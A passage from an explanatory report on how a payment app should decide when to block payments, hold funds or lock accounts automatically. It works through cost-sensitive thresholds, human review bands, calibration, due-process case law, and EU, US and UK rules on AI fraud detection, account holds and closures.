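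A model that only detects hijacked accounts would not need the exception, because it does not evaluate creditworthiness. The exception matters more for fraud checks in lending, such as software that detects forged identity documents or altered bank statements. The draft guidelines set several limits on the exception.

- Fraud detection must be the system's main intended use, ahead of all its other purposes. A tool that mainly assesses whether people are able or willing to repay does not qualify just because it also catches some fraud.
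- A system that does qualify stays outside the high-risk entry even if a lender uses its output in a credit assessment. A fraud flag can therefore help to sink a loan application without making the model behind it high-risk.
- The exception does not extend to systems that fight money laundering or terrorist financing. They usually fall outside the credit-scoring entry anyway, unless they also serve to evaluate creditworthiness.
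- Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance have no such exception. A fraud-detection feature escapes the high-risk class there only if it is a distinct system in its own right.

There are good reasons to treat fraud detection differently. Missed fraud harms customers too, and a bank may have only seconds to stop a payment before the money is gone. Criminals change their methods constantly, so heavy requirements could delay the updates that keep a model useful. Fraudsters could also use detailed explanations to learn what to avoid.

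These reasons justify acting quickly and keeping some signals secret, but they do much less to justify a long freeze. A bank that has to freeze an account in two seconds does not have to leave it frozen for three weeks without review, and an employee can review the case without revealing anything to the customer. However, the exception covers the whole system, so it removes the Act's requirements for the entire freeze. The bank may still have duties under data protection law, which can treat the freeze as a significant decision.

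Even the systems on the list do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The requirements were due to apply in August 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

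### Rules in the United States

California and Colorado each have their own test for which decisions matter, and the main duties in both states start on 1 January 2027. A federal policy on "high-impact AI" covers government agencies.

| | California | Colorado | Federal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Larger businesses, and those that handle or sell a lot of personal data | Organisations of any size, including non-profits | Federal agencies |
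| What the AI does | Replaces human decision-making, with no qualified person involved | Materially influences the decision | Provides a principal basis for the decision |
| Which decisions | Providing or denying financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare | Decisions in the same areas, plus insurance and essential public services | Those with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety |
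| Main duties | Advance notice, an opt-out or human appeal, access to information, risk assessments | Advance notice, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, correction of data, human review on request, records for three years | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and appeals |
| Timing | Final; duties start on 1 January 2027 | Starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it | Issued in April 2025, with a year for agencies to comply |

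The federal policy is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, and the table describes it as it read when issued. A payment company would normally encounter it only when supplying a federal agency.

California's regulations, issued under the state's privacy law, apply only if a company uses the system's output without human involvement, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists an opt-out and an appeal among the new rights. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison of the two states' rules written for privacy professionals, explains that a business can generally choose which of the two to offer.

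Colorado's law covers more systems than California's rules. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a score or recommendation materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Suppose a loan officer reads a model's score, studies the applicant's file and then refuses the loan partly because of the score. California's rules would not cover the system because of the officer's work, but Colorado's law would. The applicant could ask for a human review, though the company has to provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

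The Colorado law, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaced the broader 2024 Colorado AI Act. That act would have regulated "high-risk" systems but never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted at the time that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law's start.

The state published interim draft rules on 6 October and kept the January date, but promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise would not bind the attorney general. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. By contrast, the privacy group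 EPIC says the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such systems and leaves people unable to sue when a company violates their rights.

One of those exemptions could cover the payment app's most harmful feature, the account lock. A lock restricts access to a financial service, which would ordinarily be an adverse outcome under Colorado's law. But the law excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", including identity verification and monitoring. The same sentence ends by mentioning controls "required under state or federal law", and it is unclear whether those words limit the whole exclusion or only its last few items. If they limit only the last items, a Colorado customer wrongly locked out of her money would have no right under this law to an explanation or a human review. A separate clause already lets companies withhold information that would compromise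 legally required fraud-prevention programmes, so the legislature could have protected those programmes' secrets without excluding locks.

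## Calculating when to act automatically and when to ask a person

A consequence level ranks the payment app's features but doesn't determine how the app should handle each payment. Suppose the app's fraud model estimates a 3% probability that the joiner's £600 payment to the timber merchant is fraudulent. The app can let the payment through, hold it automatically or pass it to an employee. If the company can roughly price each kind of error, it can calculate which choice has the lowest expected cost.

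### The threshold for acting

Call a case bad if the app should act on it, for instance because a thief is making the payment, and let *p* be the probability that it is bad. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful action and *M* the cost of a missed case. Leaving the case alone is a mistake only if the case is bad, so its expected cost is *pM*. Acting is a mistake only if the case is good, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. The app should act when leaving the case alone would cost more:

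*pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*

Adding *pW* to both sides and dividing by *W* + *M* gives the threshold:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

The formula comes from cost-sensitive classification, a branch of machine learning that considers how harmful errors are as well as how many there are. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) set out a general version that also accounts for the consequences of correct decisions. A model that picks the more likely of two answers uses a 50% threshold, which is right only if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

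Suppose a wrongly held payment costs £20, mostly in delay and annoyance, and a missed fraud costs £400. The threshold is 20/420, or 4.8%. The app should hold even a payment that is 95% likely to be genuine, because missing a fraud costs 20 times as much as holding a genuine payment. The joiner's payment goes through because its chance of being fraudulent is only 3%.

At these prices, the higher of the two thresholds in the earlier example of 100,000 payments is slightly better. Of the 730 extra payments that the lower threshold stopped, only 30, or 4.1%, were fraudulent. The higher threshold lets through £12,000 more fraud but saves customers £14,000 worth of delay.

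A wrongful lock does far more harm. For someone like the joiner, who keeps all her money in the app, two weeks without it might cost £3,000 in lost work, missed rent and late fees. If a hijacker typically steals £1,000, the threshold is 3,000/(3,000 + 1,000), or 75%. So the app should hold many payments that are probably genuine, but lock an account only if someone has very probably hijacked it.

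Costs also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of a card issuer, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while refusing a legitimate one costs a flat $20. With the example's other figures, the issuer should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, noted that in practice a system has to estimate the costs as well as the probabilities for each new case.

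The company has to measure both costs from the same starting point. *W* is the extra cost of acting, compared with leaving the case alone, when the case is good. *M* is the extra cost of leaving it alone, compared with acting, when the case is bad. Elkan found a published German credit dataset that used inconsistent starting points. It counted the profit a bank gave up by refusing a good borrower as a cost, but didn't count the same profit as a gain when the bank made the loan. The threshold is the same either way in this case, but a bank that used those costs to calculate its earnings from lending would get the wrong answer.

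### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The threshold works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose the model rates a group of accounts as 80% likely to be hijacked, but only 40% of them are. The app locks all of them because 80% is above the threshold. The expected cost is £1,800 per account, compared with £400 for leaving it open.

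A badly calibrated model can still rank cases in the right order. Elkan describes this in naive Bayes classifiers, simple models whose estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1. The company can then keep the ranking and correct the estimates by checking what share of past cases at each score were bad. This is difficult because the company may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent.

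Training data can distort the probabilities too. Because fraud is rare, developers sometimes train a model on a set in which half the payments are fraudulent. A score of 90% in that set means odds of 9 to 1. If only one real payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. An app that treated 90% as the real probability would block payments it should have let through. The correction assumes that frauds and genuine payments each look the same as they did in training, and that only their proportions have changed. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and using the costs to set the threshold.

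### The review band

An employee's review costs money, but it can prevent both kinds of error. Let *R* be the cost of one review, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. The app should refer a case when even the cheaper automatic choice has a higher expected cost than a review. Both of these must then be true:

*pM* > *R* and (1 − *p*)*W* > *R*

The review band therefore runs from *p* = *R*/*M* to *p* = 1 − *R*/*W*. This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow derived in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify a case. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the idea of choosing such a rule by its expected cost. If both errors are equally bad, the system should ask a person whenever its best guess has more than an *R*/*W* chance of being wrong.

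The table uses a review cost of £5.

| Feature | Wrongful action | Missed case | Threshold without review | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment block | £20 | £400 | 4.8% | 1.25% to 75% |
| Account lock | £3,000 | £1,000 | 75% | 0.5% to 99.8% |
| Expense label | 10p | 10p | 50% | None |

An employee now reviews the joiner's payment, which would otherwise have gone through automatically. The app should hardly ever lock an account by itself, because doing so is cheaper than a review only if fewer than one in 600 automatic locks would be wrong. An expense label is never worth reviewing, because a review costs 50 times as much as a wrong label.

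*R*, the cost of a review, includes the customer's waiting time as well as the employee's wages. If the delay to her payment costs the joiner £3, the review costs £8 and the band shrinks to between 2% and 60%. A long queue narrows the band further, so its width depends on how many reviewers the company employs.

Poor calibration affects the band as well as the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate limits for each class of case. The payment company could similarly test each edge of the band against its own records.

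### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose reviewers get 10% of good cases and 10% of bad cases wrong. A review then costs:

*R* + 0.1 × [*pM* + (1 − *p*)*W*]

For a payment at the 4.8% threshold, this comes to £8.81, compared with £19.05 for either automatic choice. For an account at the 75% threshold, it is £155, compared with £750. Review is still by far the best option for the cases that are hardest for the model.

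Human review is less useful elsewhere. The band for payments shrinks to about 2–22%, and the band for locks to about 25–96%. The lower limit for locks rises so much because fallible reviewers can lock the accounts of honest customers whom the app would have left alone. If 100 accounts each have a 5% probability of being hijacked, leaving them all open costs £5,000. If employees review them all, they wrongly lock nine or ten of the 95 honest customers' accounts, and the total cost rises to £29,500.

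Real reviewers' error rates will vary by type of case, and reviewers who know that hijackings are rare may be slower to lock an account. Still, the company cannot assume that sending more cases to people is always safer. It needs to know how often its reviewers lock accounts wrongly and how often they miss hijackings.

### Why most flagged payments are genuine

Suppose the app grows to 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent and 999,000 are genuine. A good model might detect 90% of the frauds and wrongly flag only 0.5% of the genuine payments. It would then flag 900 frauds and 4,995 genuine payments, so 85% of the 5,895 flagged payments would be genuine.

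The reason is that the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent, is low. If fraud rose to 1% of payments, the same model would flag 9,000 frauds and 4,950 genuine payments, and only 35% of its flags would be wrong. A company therefore cannot use a supplier's detection and false-alarm rates to work out how many of its flagged customers will be honest without also knowing its base rate.

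Overall accuracy is even less informative. The model classifies 99.5% of the million payments correctly, but an app that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. The Conversation's *Your bank's AI just blocked your payment* (2026), written by a former financial-services data scientist, warns that a system described as "99% accurate" can still fail millions of people.

Whether it is acceptable for 85% of flags to be wrong depends on what the app does with them. Holding all 5,895 payments would cost genuine customers £99,900 and prevent £360,000 of fraud. Reviewing them all would cost only £29,475, if the company had enough accurate reviewers. Locking an account for each flag would prevent £900,000 of theft, but the wrongful locks would cost almost £15 million.

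Michigan's automated fraud detection system did much worse. It accused nearly 40,000 people who had applied for unemployment benefits, and 93% of the accusations were wrong (Ho, Martin and colleagues, *Evaluation as Due Process*, 2025). The threshold formula would justify such a system only if missing a fraud did more than 13 times as much harm as accusing an innocent person.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

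US courts weigh similar quantities when they decide what procedures the government owes someone before it takes away a benefit. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had provisionally decided he was no longer disabled. He disputed this in writing, but his benefits stopped that July. He argued that the Constitution, which forbids the government to take property without "due process of law", entitled him to a hearing first.

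The Court considered three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The first factor resembles *W*. The second covers the probability of a wrongful action and how much a review would reduce it. The third includes *R* and the cost of paying people who are not entitled to the money. The due process clauses bind governments, not private payment companies, but a company faces the same choice between checking before it acts and correcting errors afterward.

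The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that he would receive full back pay if he won later and that disability benefits, unlike the welfare payments in an earlier case, did not depend on financial need. The decisions relied mostly on doctors' written reports, so an oral hearing would add little accuracy. Hearings would also be expensive, and the money might come "out of the pockets of the deserving". The Court accepted that a claimant could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing.

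The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The government instead cited an overall reversal rate of 3.3%, which left out successful challenges at the earlier, quicker stage of reconsideration. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such statistics relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. A company can similarly make its own error rate look large or small by choosing which cases to count.

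The majority said procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Eldridge may have been one of the exceptions, because back pay could not have undone the harm to his family. Justice Brennan's dissent noted indications that, after the benefits stopped, the family lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

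### Dignity and equality

Suppose the app's refund model estimates a 99.9% chance that the joiner's £600 claim is false. Refusing it has an expected cost of 60p and a review costs £5, so on cost alone the app should refuse the claim without asking anyone. But if she is honest, the app will have treated her as a liar and given her no chance to respond.

The law professor Jerry Mashaw made the best-known objection to this kind of reasoning in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, arguing that the three factors emphasise technique at the expense of values. A person who has no part in a decision loses "dignity and self-respect", in Mashaw's words, and that loss matters even if the decision is correct. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) similarly argue that an AI model's accuracy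 across a population does not by itself justify what an institution does to one individual, who needs an effective opportunity to challenge the model's conclusion.

*Giving Substance to Process* argues that due process has always included equality and fairness, but a calculation in pounds can favour people who have more to lose. It would count a contractor's loss of a £3,000 job as 50 times worse than a customer's loss of the £60 she needed for food, though the customer may suffer more.

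Lawson, Ferguson and Montero, defending the Court in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!*, reply that critics have misread the case. They trace the three factors to the government's brief and note that a trade union federation supporting Eldridge accepted them. They think the Court was giving lawyers a way to organise arguments about fairness rather than a formula, since the factors have no common unit and the Court never said that accuracy is the only purpose of a procedure. They concede that later courts have treated the factors as a test. This defence does not apply to the payment app, which does put prices into a formula and act on the answer.

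Cass (1986), reviewing a later book by Mashaw, replied that dignity gives courts no firmer guidance than cost does. Courts must weigh one person's claim to respect against other people's, and they have no obvious scale for doing so. A customer who has lost savings to a thief also deserves respect. Mashaw admitted he had no algorithm for settling such conflicts. Cass is right that a company cannot use dignity to decide whether to lock accounts at 75% or 60%. Dignity is a better argument for protections that apply at any probability, such as a reason for the decision and a chance to answer it.

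Critics also doubt that anyone has the information the balancing requires. As Cass reports, Mashaw thought it demanded enormous knowledge of the effects of procedures and what people value. In court, the person who was harmed may have to produce that evidence, and Parkin (2019) argues in *Dialogic Due Process* that this has helped bring the development of due process law close to a standstill. The joiner would be in the same position, since only the company knows how often its locks are wrong.

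Citron pointed out in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that a court looking at a single case may refuse to pay for an expert to examine the software, even though the examination could correct thousands of decisions. A £50,000 examination is not worth doing to spare one customer a £3,000 loss, but it is worth doing if it prevents 100 such losses, which total £300,000. The company should therefore compare the cost of an examination with the harm from all the decisions the system will make.

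Ho and colleagues propose that agencies measure their systems' error rates as part of due process, since the second factor depends on those rates. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, published a similar argument, which added that unfair and error-prone procedures also make officials' work less efficient. Better measurement helps with the missing information, but it does not address Mashaw's point about dignity.

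### When the company chooses a cost that the customer bears

The formula's weakest point is *W*, because the company chooses the figure but the customer suffers most of the harm. The $20 in Elkan's card example reflects how much a refusal annoys customers, but the example has no entry for the customers' own losses.

Suppose the payment company counts only its own losses from a wrongful lock, which might be £60, including a goodwill payment like Kroo Bank's £40. If it has to refund the £1,000 that a hijacker steals, its threshold falls from 75% to 5.7%. If 100 accounts each have a 10% probability of being hijacked, locking them all saves the company £10,000 in refunds and costs it £5,400 for the 90 wrongful locks, so it comes out £4,600 ahead. If those 90 customers are all like the joiner, together they lose £270,000.

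A working review band prevents much of this harm. Even with *W* at £60, a £5 review is worthwhile up to a probability of 91.7%, so a selfish company would still send these 100 accounts to a person. But if the reviewers are overloaded, the company may go back to its automatic threshold. Bank of America stopped individual investigations in those circumstances.

A well-meaning company can also choose a low figure. If it uses the average loss of £43.50 from the earlier example of 1,000 wrongful locks, its threshold is 4.2%. This threshold minimises the total money lost, but treats a pound as equally important to everyone, including the five customers who lost £5,000 each. Using £3,000 instead gives priority to the people who could lose the most. That is a judgement about fairness, and the company should record who made it and why.

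A duty to compensate customers would bring the company's costs closer to theirs. If it had to repay the whole £3,000, its threshold would return to about 75%. But many customers never claim, and others cannot prove what they lost. If only one in ten received the money, the company would expect to pay £300 per wrongful lock, and that cost alone would put its threshold at 23%. An automatic payment of £100 for each day of a wrongful lock would work better. A two-week lock would cost the company £1,400, which gives a threshold of 58%. The company would also save money by ending the lock sooner. The duty has to cover thefts as well as wrongful locks, because otherwise the company would leave too many hijacked accounts open.

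Regulators can require the company to include the customer's losses in its calculation, or limit the share of its locks that may be wrong. Penalties have a similar effect, but a company discounts them if it doubts that anyone will catch it. Bank of America's $225 million in fines came to roughly $1,200 for each claim it had wrongly rejected. A bank that expected only a one in ten chance of such a fine would count it as $120 per claim.

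A fixed minimum of safeguards does not depend on anyone estimating *W* correctly. For example, the law could require a person to examine every lock within a day and the company to give the customer a chance to respond, however high the model's confidence score. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court weighed competing interests only above a minimum of this kind, since it said that a person must have some form of hearing before losing property for good. The dispute was about whether the hearing had to take place before disability benefits were stopped.

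A minimum safeguard will sometimes require a £5 review that prevents only pennies of expected harm, and some companies will do no more than the minimum. For an error as serious as a wrongful lock, these drawbacks are small compared with letting the company use its own estimate to decide whether the customer gets any protection. Above the minimum, the company can still use the formula to decide which cases its reviewers should see first.

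## Verifying the output and choosing an action that can be undone

The threshold formula treats the model's probability and the harm of a wrongful action as fixed, but the payment company can change both. It can check the model's output against other evidence before acting, and choose an action that does less harm to an honest customer and is easier to reverse.

### Matching the check to the consequence level

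Some checks take milliseconds, such as confirming that a refund is no larger than the original payment, while asking another institution what it knows may take hours. The company should start with the fast checks and add stronger ones as the consequence level rises.

| Level | Check to add | In the payment app | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Format | The suggested label is one of the joiner's own categories | A valid label that is wrong |
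| II | Source data | The facts behind the fraud score are correct and up to date | Anything the records leave out |
| II | The customer's confirmation | The joiner confirms that she is paying the merchant | A thief with her phone, or a fraudster who has deceived her |
| III | A second independent source | The mobile network says whether her number has just moved to another device | Cases in which the other source is wrong or slow |

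A company with a Level IV feature should confirm the model's output with a second source before acting on it. The payment app has no Level IV feature.

Source data need checking because even a good model will reach the wrong conclusion from an outdated record. ABC7 News' *Out of dough* describes a Californian bakery that could not access $212,000. Its tax number had changed when its ownership did, and the tax authority's records apparently still had the old one. The US Treasury told Bank of America that the bakery's deposits might be fraudulent. The bank investigated and "determined there was no fraud". Comparing the tax number with the date of the sale would probably have explained the mismatch much sooner.

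A customer's confirmation is reliable only if the channel it arrives through is secure. *Bank of America Refuses To Reimburse Customer After $38,000 Disappears From Account* (Emem, 2025) reports that in September 2024 a hacker persuaded Justin Chan's mobile provider to move his number to a new device. The hacker then received Chan's security codes and wired the money out. CryptoRank's *Bank of America refuses to reimburse customer after $38,000 disappears from account* reports that the bank refused a refund, saying Chan had confirmed the transaction by text message or by speaking to an employee. But a text from a hijacked number doesn't show that the customer approved the payment. The payment app should ignore confirmations from a number that has just changed devices and use a channel that the customer set up before the change.

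A deceived customer will confirm the payment through any channel, so the app needs evidence from outside the conversation. The recipient's bank can provide some by checking whether the name on the account matches the name the payer typed. EU law requires this check only for some transfers, but a new regulation will extend it to all, according to Linklaters' *Payments in 2026* (2026). The check would expose a stranger posing as the timber merchant, but not a dishonest merchant using a real name.

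### Why a second model is weak evidence

Checking with a second AI model is cheaper than checking with a mobile network, but it catches few additional errors if both models learned from the same data. If those data included few honest people who bought a new phone and paid a stranger on the same day, both models will probably mistake such a person for a hijacker.

Suppose hijackers control one account in 1,000. The app's model flags 90% of hijacked accounts and 1% of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of a hijacking by 90 and raises the probability from 0.1% to 8.3%. If a second model had the same error rates but made unrelated mistakes, its flag would multiply the odds by 90 again and raise the probability to 89%, enough to justify a lock at the 75% threshold.

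Now suppose the second model learned from the same data as the first. Among the accounts that the first model has flagged, it also flags 96% of the hijacked ones and 80% of the honest ones. Its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.2, so the probability that an account is hijacked rises from 8.3% to 9.8%. A company that assumed the models were independent would put that probability at 89%, but about nine out of ten customers it locked out would be honest.

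The company can measure this overlap by taking accounts that the first model wrongly flagged and counting how many the second model flags too. Buying the second model from another supplier doesn't help if that supplier used the same fraud reports. A second model can still be useful, since disagreement between the two is a good reason to send the case to an employee.

### From a warning to closing the account

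Once the app suspects fraud, it has several possible responses short of locking the account.

| Response | What it prevents | What a mistake costs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Some scams, if the customer believes it | A few seconds, and some trust in later warnings | The customer continues |
| Extra identity check | Theft by someone who has only the password | A minute or two, or far more if she cannot pass | She passes the check |
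| Short hold | A payment leaving before anyone can ask about it | A delay of hours or days | The app releases the payment |
| Block on one payment | That payment | A missed deadline, or the trouble of paying another way | She pays again, if there is still time |
| Partial limit | Losses above the limit | She cannot make large or unfamiliar payments | The app removes the limit |
| Full lock | All further theft from the account | Everything she needed the account for | The company reopens it, but cannot restore a lost tenancy |
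| Closure | Any later use of the account | Weeks of moving wages and bills elsewhere | Usually she has to start again with another provider |

The order is approximate, since blocking a house deposit can do more harm than a week of low spending limits.

The company should use the mildest response that would work against the particular fraud it suspects. An identity check stops a thief who has stolen a password, but not a scam in which the joiner makes the payment herself, because she will pass the check. A warning might stop the scam, but the thief will ignore it.

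### How a milder action changes the threshold

A milder action lowers *W*, the cost of a wrongful action, so it is justified at a lower probability. But it may prevent less of the loss. Suppose a hijacker would steal £1,000, and the company can choose among three responses.

| Response | Cost to an honest customer | Theft prevented | Threshold, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | £1 | £600 | 0.2% |
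| Partial limit | £100 | £900 | 10% |
| Full lock | £3,000 | £1,000 | 75% |

These thresholds compare each response with doing nothing, but the app should also compare the responses with each other. A lock prevents only £100 more theft than a limit and costs an honest customer £2,900 more, so it is the better choice only when the probability of theft is above 2,900/(2,900 + 100), or 97%. Similarly, a limit is better than an identity check only above about 25%. The app should therefore check the customer's identity between 0.2% and 25%, limit the account between 25% and 97%, and lock it only above 97%. A company that has no response between an identity check and a lock will lock out many customers whom a limit would have protected well enough.

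A low threshold also means that the action affects many more honest people, so the company has to estimate its cost accurately. The £1 estimate for an identity check is right only if honest customers can pass it. Someone who has lost her phone or whose passport has expired may be locked out. If one honest customer in 100 fails and loses £3,000, the average cost is about £31, and the threshold rises from 0.2% to almost 5%. The company can lower the threshold again by offering another way to prove identity, such as a video call.

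### When the money cannot be recovered

Chan said that the hacker made all three transfers within about three hours, starting at two or three in the morning. An employee who arrived at nine would have been too late to stop the transfers or recover the money. If a thief can move money beyond recovery overnight, the app has to act before anyone reviews the case.

The formula supports this argument. With £38,000 at risk and no prospect of recovering it, even a lock that costs an honest customer £3,000 is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 7%. A hold until morning might cost her £50, and would be worthwhile above about 0.1%. If the bank could usually recover most of the money later, it would have less reason to act so early.

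Many thefts leave more time to respond. *Florida couple sues Truist Bank after 520 fraudulent withdrawals* (Axelbank, 2026) reports on an elderly couple who say the bank failed to stop or reimburse withdrawals that wiped out their life savings. If their claim is correct, the bank didn't have to decide within seconds. A limit on unusual withdrawals, or a phone call after the first few, could have saved most of the money without locking the couple out of their account.

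### Designing a temporary hold

Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, says Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that he was still trying to get the money back 18 months later. Horn says the closure almost ruined his business, and he is suing to recover the money and win protections for other customers. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. A bank may have good reasons to stop serving a business, but it needs a separate reason to keep the balance, and that reason should be stronger the longer it keeps the money.

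A temporary hold needs an expiry time so that a quick decision doesn't become a long one by default. Suppose a one-day lock prevents a £1,000 theft if the threat is real, but costs the joiner £100 if it isn't. The lock is worthwhile if the probability of theft is above 9%. If continuing it for two weeks would cost her £3,000, that probability would have to be above 75%. The company should treat the extension as a new decision and look for new evidence, because the score that justified the first day may be far too low to justify the second week.

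The hold also needs a named employee who can end it, and a deputy for days off. Bank of America seems to have had no such employee for the unemployed people whose benefit accounts it froze during the pandemic. The CFPB found that they could not report problems online or in a branch, and spent hours a day for weeks waiting on the phone. The bank often sent them to California's unemployment department for verification, although it knew the department was overstretched. The Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) reported that a federal court sent claims by more than 100,000 Californians to trial in August 2026. The jury may have to decide whether the bank acted with "malice or oppression", according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), by the claimants' lawyers, Altshuler Berzon.

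Customers should keep access to essential payments during a hold. The app could let the joiner pay her landlord, energy supplier and anyone else she has paid for several months, and spend £50 a day on her card. A hijacker gains little by paying her rent but could redirect the money by changing the landlord's bank details, so the app should refuse changes to any of these recipients' details while the hold lasts.

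When the time runs out, the hold should end unless an employee has confirmed that it should continue. Otherwise, a backlog of cases lengthens every wrongful lock, and the company has little reason to clear it. However, most locked accounts may really have been hijacked. If 100 accounts each have an 80% probability of hijacking, reopening them all to whoever is logged in would hand about 80 to thieves. The app should therefore restore access to the account's owner after a fresh identity check, and keep a limit on new recipients for a few days. If a court order or money-laundering law requires the company to keep holding the money, an employee should confirm the legal basis and set a date to check it again.

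### UK and EU rules on holds and closures

The UK allows payment firms to delay a suspicious transfer by up to four business days. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the firm must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud, and must establish them by the end of the business day after it receives the order. If the joiner orders her payment on a Monday, the app has until the end of Tuesday to find those grounds and until the end of Friday to finish its enquiries.

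The firm may use the delay only to contact the payer, the police or other relevant parties to find out whether to make the payment. Once it knows that it should, it must pay at once rather than wait for the fourth day. It must also tell the payer about the delay and what it needs from her, unless doing so would be unlawful or it comes to suspect that she is involved. The power covers sterling transfers within the UK that the payer starts, but not card payments that a shop starts.

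The company cannot assume that its cost formula satisfies this test. At the 4.8% threshold, the company would hold payments that are 95% likely to be genuine. The Financial Conduct Authority names no percentage, but it expects an "objective factual foundation" and says an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. A score that is high only because the joiner has a new phone and a new supplier would justify asking her about the payment, but it would be weak grounds for a four-day delay.

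A firm that uses the power must cover any interest and charges that the delay causes, including a third party's late-payment fee, but not wider losses. If the merchant charges the joiner £15 for paying late, the firm has to reimburse her, but if the late timber costs her a £3,000 job, these rules don't require the firm to cover that loss.

Closing an account normally requires much more notice. UK firms must give at least 90 days' notice and a specific explanation for open-ended contracts made since 28 April 2026, and at least two months' notice for older contracts. The government lengthened the period because two months was too short for some customers to find another provider, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025).

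These protections have an exception for the customers whom a fraud model is most likely to flag. Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a firm need not give the new ninety days' notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account, or will use it, in connection with a serious crime. An earlier draft required the firm to believe this, but the government lowered the standard after the industry objected that it was too hard to meet. The notice period also covers only the end of the contract, so it does not help a customer much if the app has already locked the account.

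Wrongful account closures are hard to count. The US Senate Banking Committee's *Debanking complaints analysis* found 8,056 complaints over three years from people who said a financial institution had improperly closed their account. Some of those closures were probably justified, and many people whose accounts are wrongly closed never complain.

The EU has agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that will require the recipient's payment provider to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious, and providers to offer spending limits and blocking measures, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. A note dated 18 May in the Council of the EU's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026) described an "early second reading agreement", which comes before final adoption. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according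 to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, so providers will not have to comply before 2028.

### Assistants that act for the user

Suppose the payment company adds an AI assistant that can buy materials, send invoices and delete old records for the joiner. It resembles an assistive feature because she chose to use it, but it can act without her approving each step. If it orders £600 of the wrong timber, she may not discover the mistake until delivery.

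An AI assistant can compare prices, fill a basket or draft an invoice without asking, because these actions are easy to undo. It should ask before it pays a new seller, sends the invoice or permanently deletes a record. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Agency and Control*, part of the US consumer organisation's proposed standard for AI financial products, would require explicit confirmation before an AI system carries out a transaction. It would also require that the user know when the system moves from giving advice to spending money. The standard is a recommendation with no legal force.

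If the assistant asks the joiner to approve every step, she will soon approve them by habit. At 40 steps a day, only one of them irreversible, she would get 1,200 prompts a month, of which 30 matter. If it asks only about the irreversible steps, she gets one prompt a day and has a reason to read it.

As with the refund employees, a high approval rate does not show that users read the prompts. The company can again check by planting errors, this time in a test with volunteers and pretend money. If the volunteers catch only 10 of 100 planted errors, confirmation prompts are a poor safeguard, and the company has to rely more on undo and spending limits.

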